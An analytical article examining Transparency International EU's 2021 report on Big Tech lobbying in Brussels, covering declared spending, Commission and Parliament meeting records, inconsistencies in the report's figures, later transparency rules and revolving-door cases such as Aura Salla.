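# "Deep pockets, open doors": Transparency International EU's 2021 report on Big Tech lobbying in Brussels

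## The report, its authors and the public records behind it

The European Commission proposes the European Union's laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which brings together the governments of the member states, amend and adopt them. Thousands of companies, trade unions, charities and consultancies lobby these three institutions. In *Deep pockets, open doors* (2021), Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues studied how Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, the five American technology companies known as Big Tech, lobby them.

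Transparency International EU (TI EU), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption movement Transparency International, published the report on 25 February 2021, with its policy officer Raphaël Kergueno as lead author. In the accompanying press release, *Transparency International EU report on big tech lobbying in Brussels*, Pearson (2021) wrote that the report covered the companies' activities in Brussels, Paris, Dublin and London, but conceded that patchy disclosure rules made it impossible to give a full picture of how lobbyists shape legislation. The report drew on records of access (opportunities to put a case to a decision-maker) but had no measure of influence (changes in decisions caused by the lobbying).

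EU legislation gave the companies good reason to be in Brussels. In 2015 the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker launched the Digital Single Market strategy, a programme of legislation on online trade, privacy, data protection and cybersecurity. Under his successor, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, on platforms' responsibility for what their users post, and the Digital Markets Act, on the market power of the largest platforms. Neither had become law when the report came out. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, two months later, in April 2021.

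An earlier TI EU study, *It's always sunny in Silicon Valley* (Kergueno, 2018), analysed the lobby meetings that the Commission had published for its two digital portfolios and found that companies and industry associations accounted for roughly 82% of them. The 2021 report also covered the Parliament, the associations and think tanks that the five companies belong to, and three national capitals.

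The Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of George Soros's philanthropic network, supported the project financially. Kergueno and colleagues also disclose that Michiel van Hulten, a co-author and TI EU's director at the time, had been a Council official, an MEP (Member of the European Parliament) and then a public affairs consultant with Big Tech clients. His past is directly relevant to the report's pages on the revolving door, the movement of people between public office and the companies that lobby it, though it does not alter the numbers, which come from public records. The disclosure is in an endnote to those pages, where many readers will miss it.

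### The Transparency Register and the meeting records

Most of the report's information on money and memberships comes from the Transparency Register, a public list of lobbying organisations that the Commission and the Parliament have run jointly since 2011. Organisations fill in their own entries. Under the current rules, set out in the European Parliament, Council of the EU and European Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), they must give, among other things, the interests they represent, the EU proposals they try to affect, the staff time they spend on lobbying, the associations they belong to and the people who hold their passes to the Parliament. Organisations that lobby for themselves or their members also choose a bracket for their estimated yearly lobbying costs.

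A small secretariat checks some of the entries. In 2019 it made 4,559 quality checks and judged only 53.6% of the results satisfactory. Kergueno and colleagues cite this figure as a warning about their main source. Registration was voluntary when they wrote, although a 2018 code of conduct already obliged Commissioners and their private offices to meet only registered lobbyists.

In early 2021, the only people in the Commission who had to publish their meetings with lobbyists were Commissioners, members of their private offices (known as cabinets) and Directors-General, who head the departments. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for more transparency, puts their number at around 400. The officials under them, who do much of the drafting, published nothing. In the Parliament, the duty applied to committee chairs, rapporteurs (the MEPs who lead the work on a proposal) and "shadow" rapporteurs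 (who follow the proposal for the other political groups), and only for meetings about a file in their charge. Other MEPs could choose whether to publish, and 48% of all MEPs had published at least one meeting. The Council had no such duty, though some member states' delegations in Brussels published meetings voluntarily.

TI EU gathers these records on its website Integrity Watch EU, which it launched in October 2014. According to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2024), in *Integrity Watch EU at 10*, the site began with MEPs' outside incomes and added Commission meetings once the Commission began to publish them, scattered over more than 90 web pages. The Commission did not put them in one open dataset until 2022. The platform adds a link between each Commission meeting and the lobbyist's register entry, so users can sort meetings by type of organisation and work out, for instance, what share went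 to business. All the data are self-reported, and TI EU does not check them independently and disclaims responsibility for their accuracy.

### Definitions and method

Kergueno and colleagues define lobbying broadly, as any direct or indirect communication with public officials that an organised interest group makes, or has others make, to influence public decisions. The definition does not imply wrongdoing, and it covers charities and trade unions as well as companies. It also covers TI EU, which has its own entry in the register. The definition includes far more than the public records do. For example, an e-mail to a junior official counts as lobbying but does not appear in any of the EU datasets.

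"Deep pockets, open doors" defines undue influence narrowly, as influence that is opaque, disproportionate and leads to decisions that serve private interests instead of the public interest. The report calls this a subtle form of corruption because the means are often legal. Registers and meeting lists can document opacity, mainly through what is missing from them. They can also show that companies obtained many more meetings than charities did, but disproportionate access is a weaker finding than disproportionate influence. They contain no evidence on whether a decision served private interests, so other sources are needed to establish whether Big Tech exercised undue influence by TI EU's own definition.

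The authors worked from six datasets, and one entry means something different in nearly every one of them.

| Dataset | What one entry records | Period given on the method page |
|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | An organisation's declaration of its costs, interests and memberships | From 1 November 2014 |
| European Commission | A lobby meeting with a Commissioner, a cabinet member or a Director-General | 1 December 2014 to 1 February 2020 |
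| European Parliament | A lobby meeting that an MEP published, by duty or by choice | 2 July 2019 to 1 February 2020 |
| France | An "activity", which can bundle many meetings and calls on one subject | 1 July 2017 to 1 February 2020 |
| Ireland | A three-monthly "return", which can also bundle many contacts | 1 September 2015 to 1 February 2020 |
| United Kingdom | A meeting that the government published | From 1 January 2012 |

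Comparing a count of French activities with a count of British meetings would therefore make little sense. The authors also had to pick out the entries in the three national datasets that concerned EU policy, sometimes from very little information. British departments described some meetings as a "business breakfast" or a "general catchup".

The method page probably gives the wrong year for the end of the Commission data. It gives the date as 1 February 2020, yet Kergueno and colleagues report that COVID-19 came up in 15% of Commission meetings in 2020. That figure could hardly come from data that stopped before the pandemic reached Brussels. An endnote gives the end date as November 2020 and the total as 28,986 Commission meetings, while the total in the text is 30,016. The smaller total, spread over six years, is about 400 meetings a month, so the extra 1,030 would represent about two and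 a half months. Counting on from November 2020 gives an end date of about 1 February 2021, so a wrong year on the method page would explain the differences in both dates and totals.

Other mismatches are harder to explain. The executive summary gives the number of organisations in the register as "almost 13,000", but the figure a few pages later is 12,267. The upper estimate of their combined spending also falls from €2.4 billion to €2.2 billion between the same pages. In TI EU's earlier work, Kergueno counted 4,342 digital meetings up to November 2018, while the 2021 report has only 3,363, even though it covers a period about a year longer. Neither text explains the drop, which might be due to a different choice of which portfolios count as digital.

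Discrepancies of this size would not change the broad picture of who met the Commission most. But they mean that nobody could reproduce the totals from the published text alone, and that the exact figures deserve less weight than the rankings and rough proportions. The report offers its datasets on request and advises readers to verify the information before republishing it.

### Six recommendations, and the rules since 2021

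Kergueno and colleagues close with six recommendations:

1. Policymakers in all the institutions, elected or not, should accept meeting requests only from registered lobbyists.
2. They should formally record all lobby meetings, including phone calls and online meetings.
3. The institutions should publish all these meetings on one searchable platform.
4. Institutions and policymakers should do more to balance the interests they meet.
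5. National registers should make it easier to identify lobbying aimed at EU policy, and the Transparency Register should let organisations link to their national entries.
6. The EU should set up an independent ethics body to monitor conflicts of interest, revolving-door cases and compliance with the lobbying rules.

When the report was published, the three institutions had already reached a political agreement on a "mandatory" register after four years of talks. "Deep pockets, open doors" dismisses the register as mandatory in name only, because neither the Parliament nor the Council had committed to meeting only registered lobbyists. The Parliament approved the agreement in April 2021 by 645 votes to 5, and it has been in force since 1 July 2021.

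The criticism was fair, because the agreement between the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission does not outlaw lobbying without registration. Each institution agrees to make registration a precondition for certain kinds of lobbying, a principle called conditionality, but decides for itself which kinds. The sanctions are also mild. The secretariat can remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct from the register and bar it from registering again for up to two years, but it cannot impose a fine. The institutions set themselves a deadline of 2 July 2025 to review the agreement. Four months later, a joint working group published a list of measures to consider, which the EU Transparency Register's *Documents* page still describes as being for "the event of a review".

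The Parliament voted 505 to 93 in September 2023 to extend the duty to publish meetings to every MEP, according to its *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023). The vote followed the Qatargate scandal, in which prosecutors investigated allegations that foreign states had bribed MEPs. The duty to publish also covers meetings that assistants attend on an MEP's behalf. Rapporteurs must now list, in an annex to their reports, everyone who gave them input on the file. The new code of conduct, set out in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024), requires MEPs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists ("shall") but only advises them to limit those meetings to registered lobbyists ("should").

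The Commission followed in December 2024 with *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082*, which allows all managers down to heads of unit to meet only registered lobbyists and requires them to publish the date, participants, subject and minutes of each meeting within two weeks. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, estimated that this extended the rules to about 1,100 more officials. Published meetings with lobbyists rose to 5,813 in roughly the first four months of the new Commission, from 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. Much of the lobbying that the 2021 report set out to describe must have taken place at levels where nobody had to record it.

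The minutes may prove more useful than the extra meetings because they have to state the main points raised and the positions expressed. A researcher can now compare what a company asked for with what the Commission later proposed. This would not prove that the request caused the proposal, but in 2021 the published Commission records did not allow even that comparison. However, the Commission has stopped sorting its meetings by policy area, which makes it harder to repeat the 2021 report's calculations for digital policy.

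The register has grown sharply under these rules. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) reports that it held 17,269 organisations on 27 April 2026, of which 4,112 had joined in 2025. For most of the previous decade, new registrations had numbered in the hundreds each year. Kergueno attributes the jump largely to the new requirements, which seems right, since organisations must now register before they can meet a head of unit. Lobbying has not necessarily grown as much, because many of the newcomers may have been lobbying for years without registering.

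The largest gap is in the Parliament, where MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists. MEPs must publish these meetings, but the public learns little beyond a name and a subject, because the register has no entry showing who funds the organisation or what it spends. Meetings with registered lobbyists are also often hard to match to the register, because only slightly more than half of MEPs, according to Kergueno, log them under the organisation's official register name.

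The Commission's rules do not apply when the Commission itself has asked an organisation for facts, data or expertise. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. On 6 February 2025, five weeks after the stricter rules took effect, the Commission held a closed roundtable on Omnibus I, a law that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains. Of the 110 organisations listed as participants, 12 were not on the register. The Commission did not publish the list, and TI EU obtained it 17 months later through a request for access to documents. The rules still do not cover staff below head of unit, and Freund, a German Green MEP, wants the ban on unregistered lobbyists to cover everyone in the Commission who works on political matters.

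Member states have done less. The agreement lets each of them decide whether to apply register rules to its own delegation in Brussels, where diplomats negotiate the Council's position on new laws. On 2 December 2026, they agreed a negotiating position on a directive about lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026). The directive would require those who lobby for foreign governments to join a transparency register, and talks with the Parliament come next. It would not cover companies lobbying on their own behalf, so even if it passes, most national governments could continue to disclose as little about Google's or Microsoft's lobbying as they did in 2021.

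## What the companies declared spending, and what the figure leaves out

The "deep pockets" in the report's title refers to the companies' own estimates of their lobbying spending, declared in the Transparency Register. Companies declare this spending in brackets, and Kergueno and colleagues use the lower end of each. By that measure, Google declared €5.75 million a year, 360% more than in December 2014. Over the same six years, Apple's budget rose from €400,000 to €2 million and Microsoft's rose by 17%. Three of the ten companies with the largest budgets were technology companies, with Google first, but the ranking leaves out trade associations. Cefic, which represents the chemical industry, has long declared more than anyone else, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a study by the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory.

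### How fast the budgets grew

An increase of 360% to €5.75 million implies that Google's declared spending started at €1.25 million. An earlier TI EU analysis, *The Über-Lobbyists* (Kergueno, 2017), lists that amount for Google in both 2014 and 2015, with a note that the amounts can refer to earlier financial years. Its data came from LobbyFacts, a database that keeps old register entries after they have disappeared from the official site.

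The €1.25 million on Google's entry at the end of 2014 was what it spent on lobbying in 2013. A Reuters review of the filings, carried in Fortune's *Tech Giants Are Snapping Up Brussels Lobbyists as the EU Gets Tough* (2016), put Google's spending at €1.25–1.5 million for 2013, €3.5–4 million for 2014 and €4.25–4.5 million for 2015. The Register's *Google officially doubles EU lobbying* (2015) gives the same range for 2014. Measured from the low end of that range, the increase to €5.75 million is 64%.

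The 360% is a reasonable estimate of growth over about six years, because the final figure probably also described an earlier year. But half of the €4.5 million rise came between 2013 and 2014, before the Commission had published more than a few weeks of meetings. Apple's fivefold rise is also smaller when measured from 2014. Apple declared €700,000–799,000 for that year, and its budget nearly tripled afterwards.

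Facebook's spending grew faster than either of theirs, although the report shows its budget only in a chart. It declared €400,000–499,000 for 2014, and the increases reported by LobbyControl imply €4.25 million by 2020, roughly ten times as much. Some of this growth may reflect more complete accounting. For 2014, The Register lists the equivalent of 4.2 full-time lobbyists at Facebook and six at Amazon, and both companies' declared spending works out at about €100,000 per lobbyist. The figure is nearly €400,000 for Google, which had nine lobbyists, and more than €550,000 for Microsoft, which had 7.2. Salaries alone could hardly explain such a gap between companies lobbying the same institutions. Either Google and Microsoft spent far more on things other than staff, or Facebook and Amazon left out some of their costs.

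By 2023 Facebook, now Meta, declared €8 million in lobbying spending and about 17 full-time lobbyists, according to The Next Web (2023). That is around €470,000 per lobbyist, close to what Google and Microsoft had declared nine years earlier.

### Consultancies and hidden costs

The companies also pay consultancies and law firms to lobby for them. Kergueno and colleagues found 26 such firms on the register, which together received between €3 million and nearly €8 million from the five companies in the latest year. Using the upper end of the range instead of the lower more than doubles this total, though it makes little difference to the figure for a single large company.

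The consultancies' fees are "not automatically included" in the companies' own totals, as Pearson put it. Some may be included, so adding the fees to those totals could count some money twice. LobbyControl leaves consultancies and law firms out of its own totals for this reason. The five companies declared just under €19 million between them in 2020–21, and the consultancies' fees could add anything from nothing to more than 40% to that figure.

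Clients' and consultancies' declarations also do not always match. Danone, the food company, reported paying a consultancy called Acumen €50,000–99,999 in 2025, but LobbyControl could not find Danone among the clients in Acumen's entry for the same period. Since the 2021 report, Corporate Europe Observatory has attributed €2.84 million of consultancy spending to Amazon, €2.3 million to Apple and €1.5 million to Meta, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025). These amounts total €6.6 million, near the top of the 2021 range for all five companies.

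Companies could also legitimately leave out some work, because in 2015 the register's rules excluded conciliation and mediation meant to keep a dispute from going before a court or an administrative body. Google had spent much of 2014 trying to settle its antitrust case with Joaquín Almunia, then the Competition Commissioner, and the news site The Register concluded that Google's real spending must have been much higher than it declared. Lobbying through a company's own products is even harder to price. Kergueno and colleagues mention that Google drew criticism for mobilising YouTube creators against the EU copyright directive. Reaching them through YouTube may have cost Google very little, so even complete accounts would understate such a campaign.

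### The 66 affiliated organisations

The five companies declared that they belonged to 66 organisations, and 53% of these had at least two of the five as members. Some are technology associations, such as Digital Europe and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Others, such as the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), the think tank Bruegel, Danish Energy and Solar Power Europe, have much broader interests. The list also includes the European Internet Forum, a policy platform set up with MEPs.

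These 66 organisations had 1,152 high-level meetings with the Juncker Commission. The executive summary is easy to misread as giving that total for the five companies alone, because it names them and then gives the number of meetings "they held". The main text makes clear that the total covers all 66 organisations, and its separate count for the five companies is less than half as large.

Even when correctly attributed, the figure is weak evidence about Big Tech. Only 40% of the meetings concerned the digital single market, and about 690 were on other subjects. At AmCham EU, the digital share was a quarter. Solar Power Europe's meetings with the Commission were presumably about solar power, regardless of who its members were.

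Kergueno and colleagues concede that the register did not show whether a link involved money, or whether an organisation took the same position as its Big Tech members. According to LobbyControl, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have had to list their major funders since September 2021. MacRumors reports that the think tanks Bruegel, the Centre for European Reform, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Centre on Regulation in Europe list financial support from all five companies. These lists cannot show whether the money affected what a think tank wrote. Non-commercial organisations also stopped declaring a lobbying budget in September 2021, so the register can no longer show how much more companies spend on lobbying than charities do.

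### Lobbying in Paris, Dublin and London

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, so a company can also try to influence those laws by lobbying governments directly. In France the five declared spending €3.6 million a year, 227% more than when the French register opened in 2017. Microsoft declared the most, €1 million, while Amazon's budget grew from €100,000 to €800,000. Apple's figure of €100,000 was two years out of date. The registers do not show whether the companies also counted any of this money in their EU declarations.

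The companies declared 99 activities in France, 29 of them on EU policy, and filed 235 returns in Ireland, 36% of them on EU policy. British government departments recorded 754 meetings with the companies over eight years, 63 of them on EU matters. These totals are not comparable, since only the British one counts individual meetings. The British records also come from government departments, whereas lobbyists file the entries in France and Ireland.

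Kergueno and colleagues nevertheless write that the companies do "comparatively little" lobbying of the British government, especially compared with Ireland. The underlying counts, 754 meetings and 235 returns, cannot support a comparison in either direction. The same passage makes a narrower claim that is better supported: the companies made little visible effort to influence EU policy through London after the 2016 referendum. Of the 63 meetings on EU matters, 68% were about Brexit and only 20 were about EU policy itself.

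Shares within one country are safer to compare than totals across countries. In Ireland, 54% of Google's returns concerned the EU, compared with 40% of Facebook's and 18% of Amazon's. But not all national lobbying on EU matters aims to change EU law. Ten of the 29 French activities mentioned the transposition of EU directives, in which a country writes an already adopted directive into its own law.

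The report describes Ireland as a gateway to Brussels for these companies. The returns show that the companies raised EU matters with Irish officials, but there is no record of what the officials then did in the Council. Leaked Facebook documents cited by Kergueno and colleagues are better evidence. They describe a push to weaken the EU's data protection rules through member states, including Ireland. The documents are evidence of Facebook's intentions, but the report does not establish whether the push worked.

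### Declared spending since 2021

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the whole digital industry's declarations three times, reaching totals of €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), the campaigner Bram Vranken called the growth exponential, which overstated a rise of 16.5% in two years. The total rose a further 33.6% over the next two years.

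Most of that later increase came from outside the top ten. Euronews (2025) reported that the ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier, so they contributed about €9 million of the €38 million increase. Some of the rest may be existing lobbying declared for the first time, since the Commission's stricter rules gave thousands of organisations a reason to register in 2025.

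The two groups' most recent figure, €73 million in June 2026, is much lower than before, but it covers far fewer organisations, only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared €1 million or more. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026) describes the €73 million as spending "in 2026", but LobbyControl took the data from the register on 11 May 2026, when the latest declarations could only have covered earlier years.

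LobbyControl calculates that this group's declared spending has grown by 57.8% since 2020. This probably exaggerates the trend a little, because LobbyControl selected the organisations that are big spenders now and compared their spending with what they declared in 2020. The comparison therefore excludes any company that has since cut its budget to below €1 million.

Some organisations declare too much spending and others too little. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, changes to the register totalled €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of this was spending that organisations had failed to declare, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. LobbyControl still believes under-reporting makes its totals too low. It may be right, because an unknown organisation that claims to spend millions is much easier to spot than a large company that leaves out a few hundred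 thousand euros.

The five companies' own declarations are consistent enough to track over time. The table gives the lower end of each range. The figures for 2014 come from The Register, those for 2023 from The Next Web, and those for 2025 from AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. The 2020–21 and 2026 columns are based on LobbyControl, except for Google's €5.75 million, which comes from the 2021 report. For the other 2020–21 figures, Amazon's 2023 figure and Google's 2026 figure, the sources give only an increase, so the table shows the amount it implies.

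| Declared spend, € million | 2014 | 2020–21 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | 0.4 | 4.25 | 8 | 10 | 10 or more |
| Amazon | 0.6 | 1.75 | 2.7 | 7 | 9 |
| Apple | 0.7 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Google | 3.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| All five | 9.2 | 18.75 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 39.5 or more |

The combined total roughly doubled between 2014 and the 2021 report, and it has doubled again since. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, also puts the five companies' total at more than €35 million in 2025. Amazon's budget has grown the least steadily. It reached €3 million in 2021 and slipped in 2022, according to SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying*, then more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. A jump that large could reflect a change in what Amazon counts as well as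 in what it spends. Meta's budget may have grown since 2025 without the table showing it, because its bracket, "€10 million or more", has no upper limit.

Google is the exception to the rise. In news accounts of an October 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, puts Google's budget at €4.5 million, while Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, puts it at €5.5–6 million. Andersen's figure is almost certainly the current one, because Google had declared €4.5 million in 2025 and LobbyControl recorded an increase of €1 million in the year to May 2026.

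Google declares slightly less today than it did when TI EU made it the report's main example, and the fall is larger after inflation. Meta and Apple had overtaken it by 2023, and Microsoft and Amazon by 2025, so Google has gone from the largest budget of the five in 2021 to the smallest now. Google still had more recorded meetings with EU policymakers after the June 2024 election than any other big technology company, according to iMagazine's *Apple jednym z największych korporacyjnych lobbystów w Brukseli* (2026).

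## Who met officials, and who changed sides

Meeting records measure access more directly than spending does, because each entry shows that an official met a lobbyist. Kergueno and colleagues counted 540 published meetings that the five companies held with Commissioners, cabinet members or Directors-General under Jean-Claude Juncker, from late 2014 to late 2019. Google had the most, at about 42 a year.

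| | High-level Commission meetings under Juncker | Meetings published by MEPs since July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 212 | 50 |
| Microsoft | 112 | 28 |
| Facebook | 109 | 40 |
| Amazon | 60 | 17 |
| Apple | 46 | 18 |
| Total in the report | 540 | 153 |

The Commission counts add up to 539, one short of the report's total. More importantly, "Deep pockets, open doors" calls Google the most prolific lobby group in Brussels, but its chart of meetings under the Juncker and von der Leyen Commissions appears to put BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, ahead by 267 to 239. Airbus is third and the European Trade Union Confederation fourth, ahead of Microsoft and Facebook. Google had the most meetings of any company, so the text probably ranks only companies, while the chart also includes associations and unions.

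Google's lead over the other technology companies also appears to have disappeared by 2020. Subtracting the Juncker meetings from the chart's totals leaves 27 for Google, 29 for Microsoft and 28 for Facebook under von der Leyen. Google had spent the Juncker years defending itself in three large antitrust cases, which gave it and the Commission more reason to meet. Kergueno and colleagues similarly suggest that Apple and Amazon ranked only 39th and 68th under von der Leyen because they faced less antitrust scrutiny at the time.

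The companies that declared the most spending also tended to have the most meetings. A company with more at stake in Brussels has reason to hire more lobbyists, and officials have more reason to meet with it, so this pattern does not show that the money bought the meetings.

### How business-heavy the digital meetings were

Companies and business associations accounted for 84% of the 3,363 high-level meetings on digital policy under Juncker and 75% of the 1,212 under von der Leyen. Kergueno and colleagues conclude that civil society played a much smaller role than business in discussions of the digital economy.

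The 84% covers all businesses, or about 2,825 meetings, most of which were not with Big Tech. Even if all 540 of the five companies' meetings had been on digital policy, they would make up less than a fifth of those meetings. The other businesses did not necessarily want what Google wanted. Publishers and record companies, for example, supported the copyright directive that Google opposed.

The fall from 84% to 75% also overstates the change. The von der Leyen figure covers three portfolios, including Commissioner Věra Jourová's, Values and Transparency. Of the 209 meetings in her portfolio, only 44% were with business and 39% were with civil society. More than half of the 209 were on subjects such as disinformation, artificial intelligence and the Digital Services Act. If all 209 are part of the 1,212, the business share in the other two portfolios was about 81%, close to the level under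 Juncker, and her portfolio accounts for most of the fall.

Jourová may have made more effort than her colleagues to hear from charities, or more charities may have asked to see her, since disinformation and elections concern many groups that have no view on the rules for online trade. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because they leave out the requests that officials turned down. Even with this more balanced set of meetings, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the five organisations that met her portfolio's officials most often.

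It is also unclear what share of meetings would be fair for business. According to Kergueno, companies and business associations made up 47% of the organisations on the Transparency Register in April 2026, and NGOs 27%. Business's 84% share of meetings is very high by that standard. But a law on online platforms affects thousands of firms, and few charities can afford staff to follow it, so business would probably hold most of the meetings even if officials accepted every request.

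The way TI EU counts meetings can raise the business share further. Kergueno explained in 2025 that Integrity Watch EU makes a separate entry for each organisation at a meeting. If nine companies and one consumer group attend the same roundtable, 90% of the entries are for business. If the 2021 report used the same method, its 84% figure is the business share of attendances, and the share of meetings with no civil society group present could have been lower.

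Each entry also has the same weight, so a short call with a junior cabinet member counts as much as two hours with a Commissioner. In 2021 the Commission's published records left out how long a meeting lasted, who had asked for it and what anyone said. The records are good evidence that business had far more opportunities than civil society to make its case on digital policy, but weak evidence of how much difference those opportunities made.

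### Meetings with MEPs

The five companies had 153 of the 12,794 meetings that MEPs had published since July 2019, or 1.2%. The main subjects were the Digital Services Act, artificial intelligence and e-evidence (a proposal on police access to electronic data held in other countries). Kergueno and colleagues say this amount of lobbying appears modest, but they draw no conclusion because 52% of MEPs had published no meetings. Many of the digital proposals had also not yet reached the Parliament.

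Later figures, from after the Parliament extended the duty to publish meetings to all MEPs, give no sign that the 2021 report missed a large number of unpublished Big Tech meetings. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) reported that the same five companies had 458 meetings with 206 MEPs in the 16 months or so after Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, or about 28 a month. According to Kergueno, MEPs published 63,518 meetings between mid-2024 and late April 2026, or roughly 3,000 a month. The five companies' share was thus still about 1%, though the two sources may not count meetings in quite the same way.

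One per cent of the meetings was still a large share for five organisations out of more than 17,000. It was also more than three times as many as the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the US diplomatic mission had combined.

The newer data also have gaps. Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, found that 88 MEPs had not declared a single meeting in their first year, and thought it more likely that they had failed to publish their meetings than that they had met nobody. "Exchange of views" was among the most common descriptions of a meeting's subject. The duty to declare covers only scheduled meetings, so conversations at receptions are not recorded.

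Companies choose which MEPs to approach, so the counts are harder to interpret. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, had 35.6% of the meetings with American organisations in Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario's data. Its members hold many important committee posts, but Kergueno told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that the Socialists, also a large group, have much less contact with Big Tech. He saw an "alignment" between the EPP and the companies on deregulation. If he is right, many of these meetings were with MEPs who already agreed with the companies. Such meetings can still matter, because a friendly MEP may need arguments or draft amendments, but a high count does not mean that the companies changed many minds.

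### The counts in 2025 and 2026

TI EU's newer figures for the Commission are much larger. Kergueno counted 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and 27 April 2026, more than in the whole of von der Leyen's first five-year term. The total has grown mainly because the duty to publish meetings is now wider, so it is poor evidence of whether lobbying has increased.

NGOs made up 27% of registered organisations but took part in only 16% of the meetings. 500 organisations, about 3% of the register, accounted for 47% of all meetings, and 84 of the 100 with the most access represented corporate interests. These figures cover every policy area, so they show that the imbalance extends well beyond digital policy, but not whether the business share in digital policy has risen or fallen since 2021. The imbalance also persists when the records include middle managers, who were missing from the earlier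 data.

The *Financial Times* analysis of October 2026 covered meetings with both the Commission and Parliament since the June 2024 election. According to Andersen, the newspaper counted 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, more than for any European company. It called these figures estimates because it had found errors and gaps in the records and had to check them by hand.

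These totals are not comparable with Google's 212 meetings under Juncker, but the companies can still be compared with one another. Apple had about a fifth as many Commission meetings as Google in the Juncker years, and about a third as many published meetings with MEPs in the 2021 report. In the new analysis, it had 85% as many meetings as Google across the Commission and Parliament. Amazon caught up almost as much. Both companies had by then raised their declared budgets several times over, and the Digital Markets Act had given both new obligations to lobby on.

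American companies in general also have more meetings than European ones. Kitson reports that Emerce, a Dutch trade publication, analysed Commission meetings from 2025 to September 2026 and found 5.5 per registered American company and 2.4 per European one. The ratio falls to 1.6 when the American figure leaves out groups such as Google, Amazon and Meta that register at a European address. These averages depend heavily on who registers. Small American firms have little reason to join the register, while many small European firms do join and bring the European average down.

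The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410 meetings, each more than any of the technology companies. Yet green groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy in the same period, which suggests that meetings do not reliably translate into influence.

The example is limited because we can't know whether the changes would have gone further without the green groups' lobbying. A group can also have hundreds of meetings without reaching the people who decide. Transport & Environment told the *Financial Times* that it had become harder to meet MEPs from the EPP, whose votes it needed most, while American companies met politicians from across the political spectrum.

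### The revolving door

A company can also gain access by hiring someone who already knows the officials. Kergueno and colleagues found that three of the five Facebook employees with lobby passes to the Parliament had worked in EU institutions until just before they joined the company.

Three out of five is a high proportion, but with so few people, one different career would have changed it by 20 percentage points. Even if the five had been a random sample of Facebook's lobbyists, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, and companies may prefer to send the Parliament people who have just left an EU institution. Other former officials could have advised Facebook without a pass. The report gives no equivalent figure for the other four companies or for lobbyists in other industries, so it cannot show that Facebook was unusual.

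The report relied on passes because little other data was available. Companies had to name only the lobbyists who held one, and no public list showed where former officials went to work. Senior officials needed their old institution's approval for any job they took within two years of leaving, but Corporate Europe Observatory found that the institutions refused fewer than 1% of these requests in 2019. The report treats this as a sign of weak vetting. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the refusal rate alone cannot confirm it, because an institution can also approve a job on conditions, such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues, and some officials may never apply for jobs that they expect it to refuse.

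The report gives British examples of people moving from politics to technology companies and the other way. Facebook hired Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, and Google hired Theo Bertram, who had advised Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. Doug Gurr, who ran Amazon's British and Irish business, became an adviser to the Cabinet Office in 2020, and Nigel Huddleston left Google in 2015 to become a Conservative MP and later a government whip. Kergueno and colleagues accept that such moves are not inherently wrong, but worry that poor oversight makes abuse more likely. They do not allege that any of these men abused his position.

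### Aura Salla, from Facebook to rapporteur

The report's main Brussels example of changing sides is Aura Salla, a Finn who worked on disinformation and electoral interference at the Commission's in-house think tank before becoming Facebook's head of EU affairs in 2020. The example has become more important since 2021 because she left the company in April 2023, won a seat in the Finnish parliament that year and became an MEP for the EPP in 2024.

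In February 2026 she became rapporteur in the Parliament's industry committee for the Digital Omnibus on data. This proposal would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and make it easier for companies to train AI systems on personal data. The post gave her a large say in revising rules she had lobbied on for Facebook, now Meta.

TI EU and six other groups wrote to the committee's party coordinators, asking them to withdraw Salla's appointment as rapporteur (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). They argued that Meta could exploit its close ties with her. She had run its EU lobbying team, and many of her former colleagues still lobbied MEPs. She had also held lobby meetings with the company in September 2024 and January 2025. Meta had been fined €2.6 billion under the GDPR over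 five years, so it had much to gain if the law were weakened.

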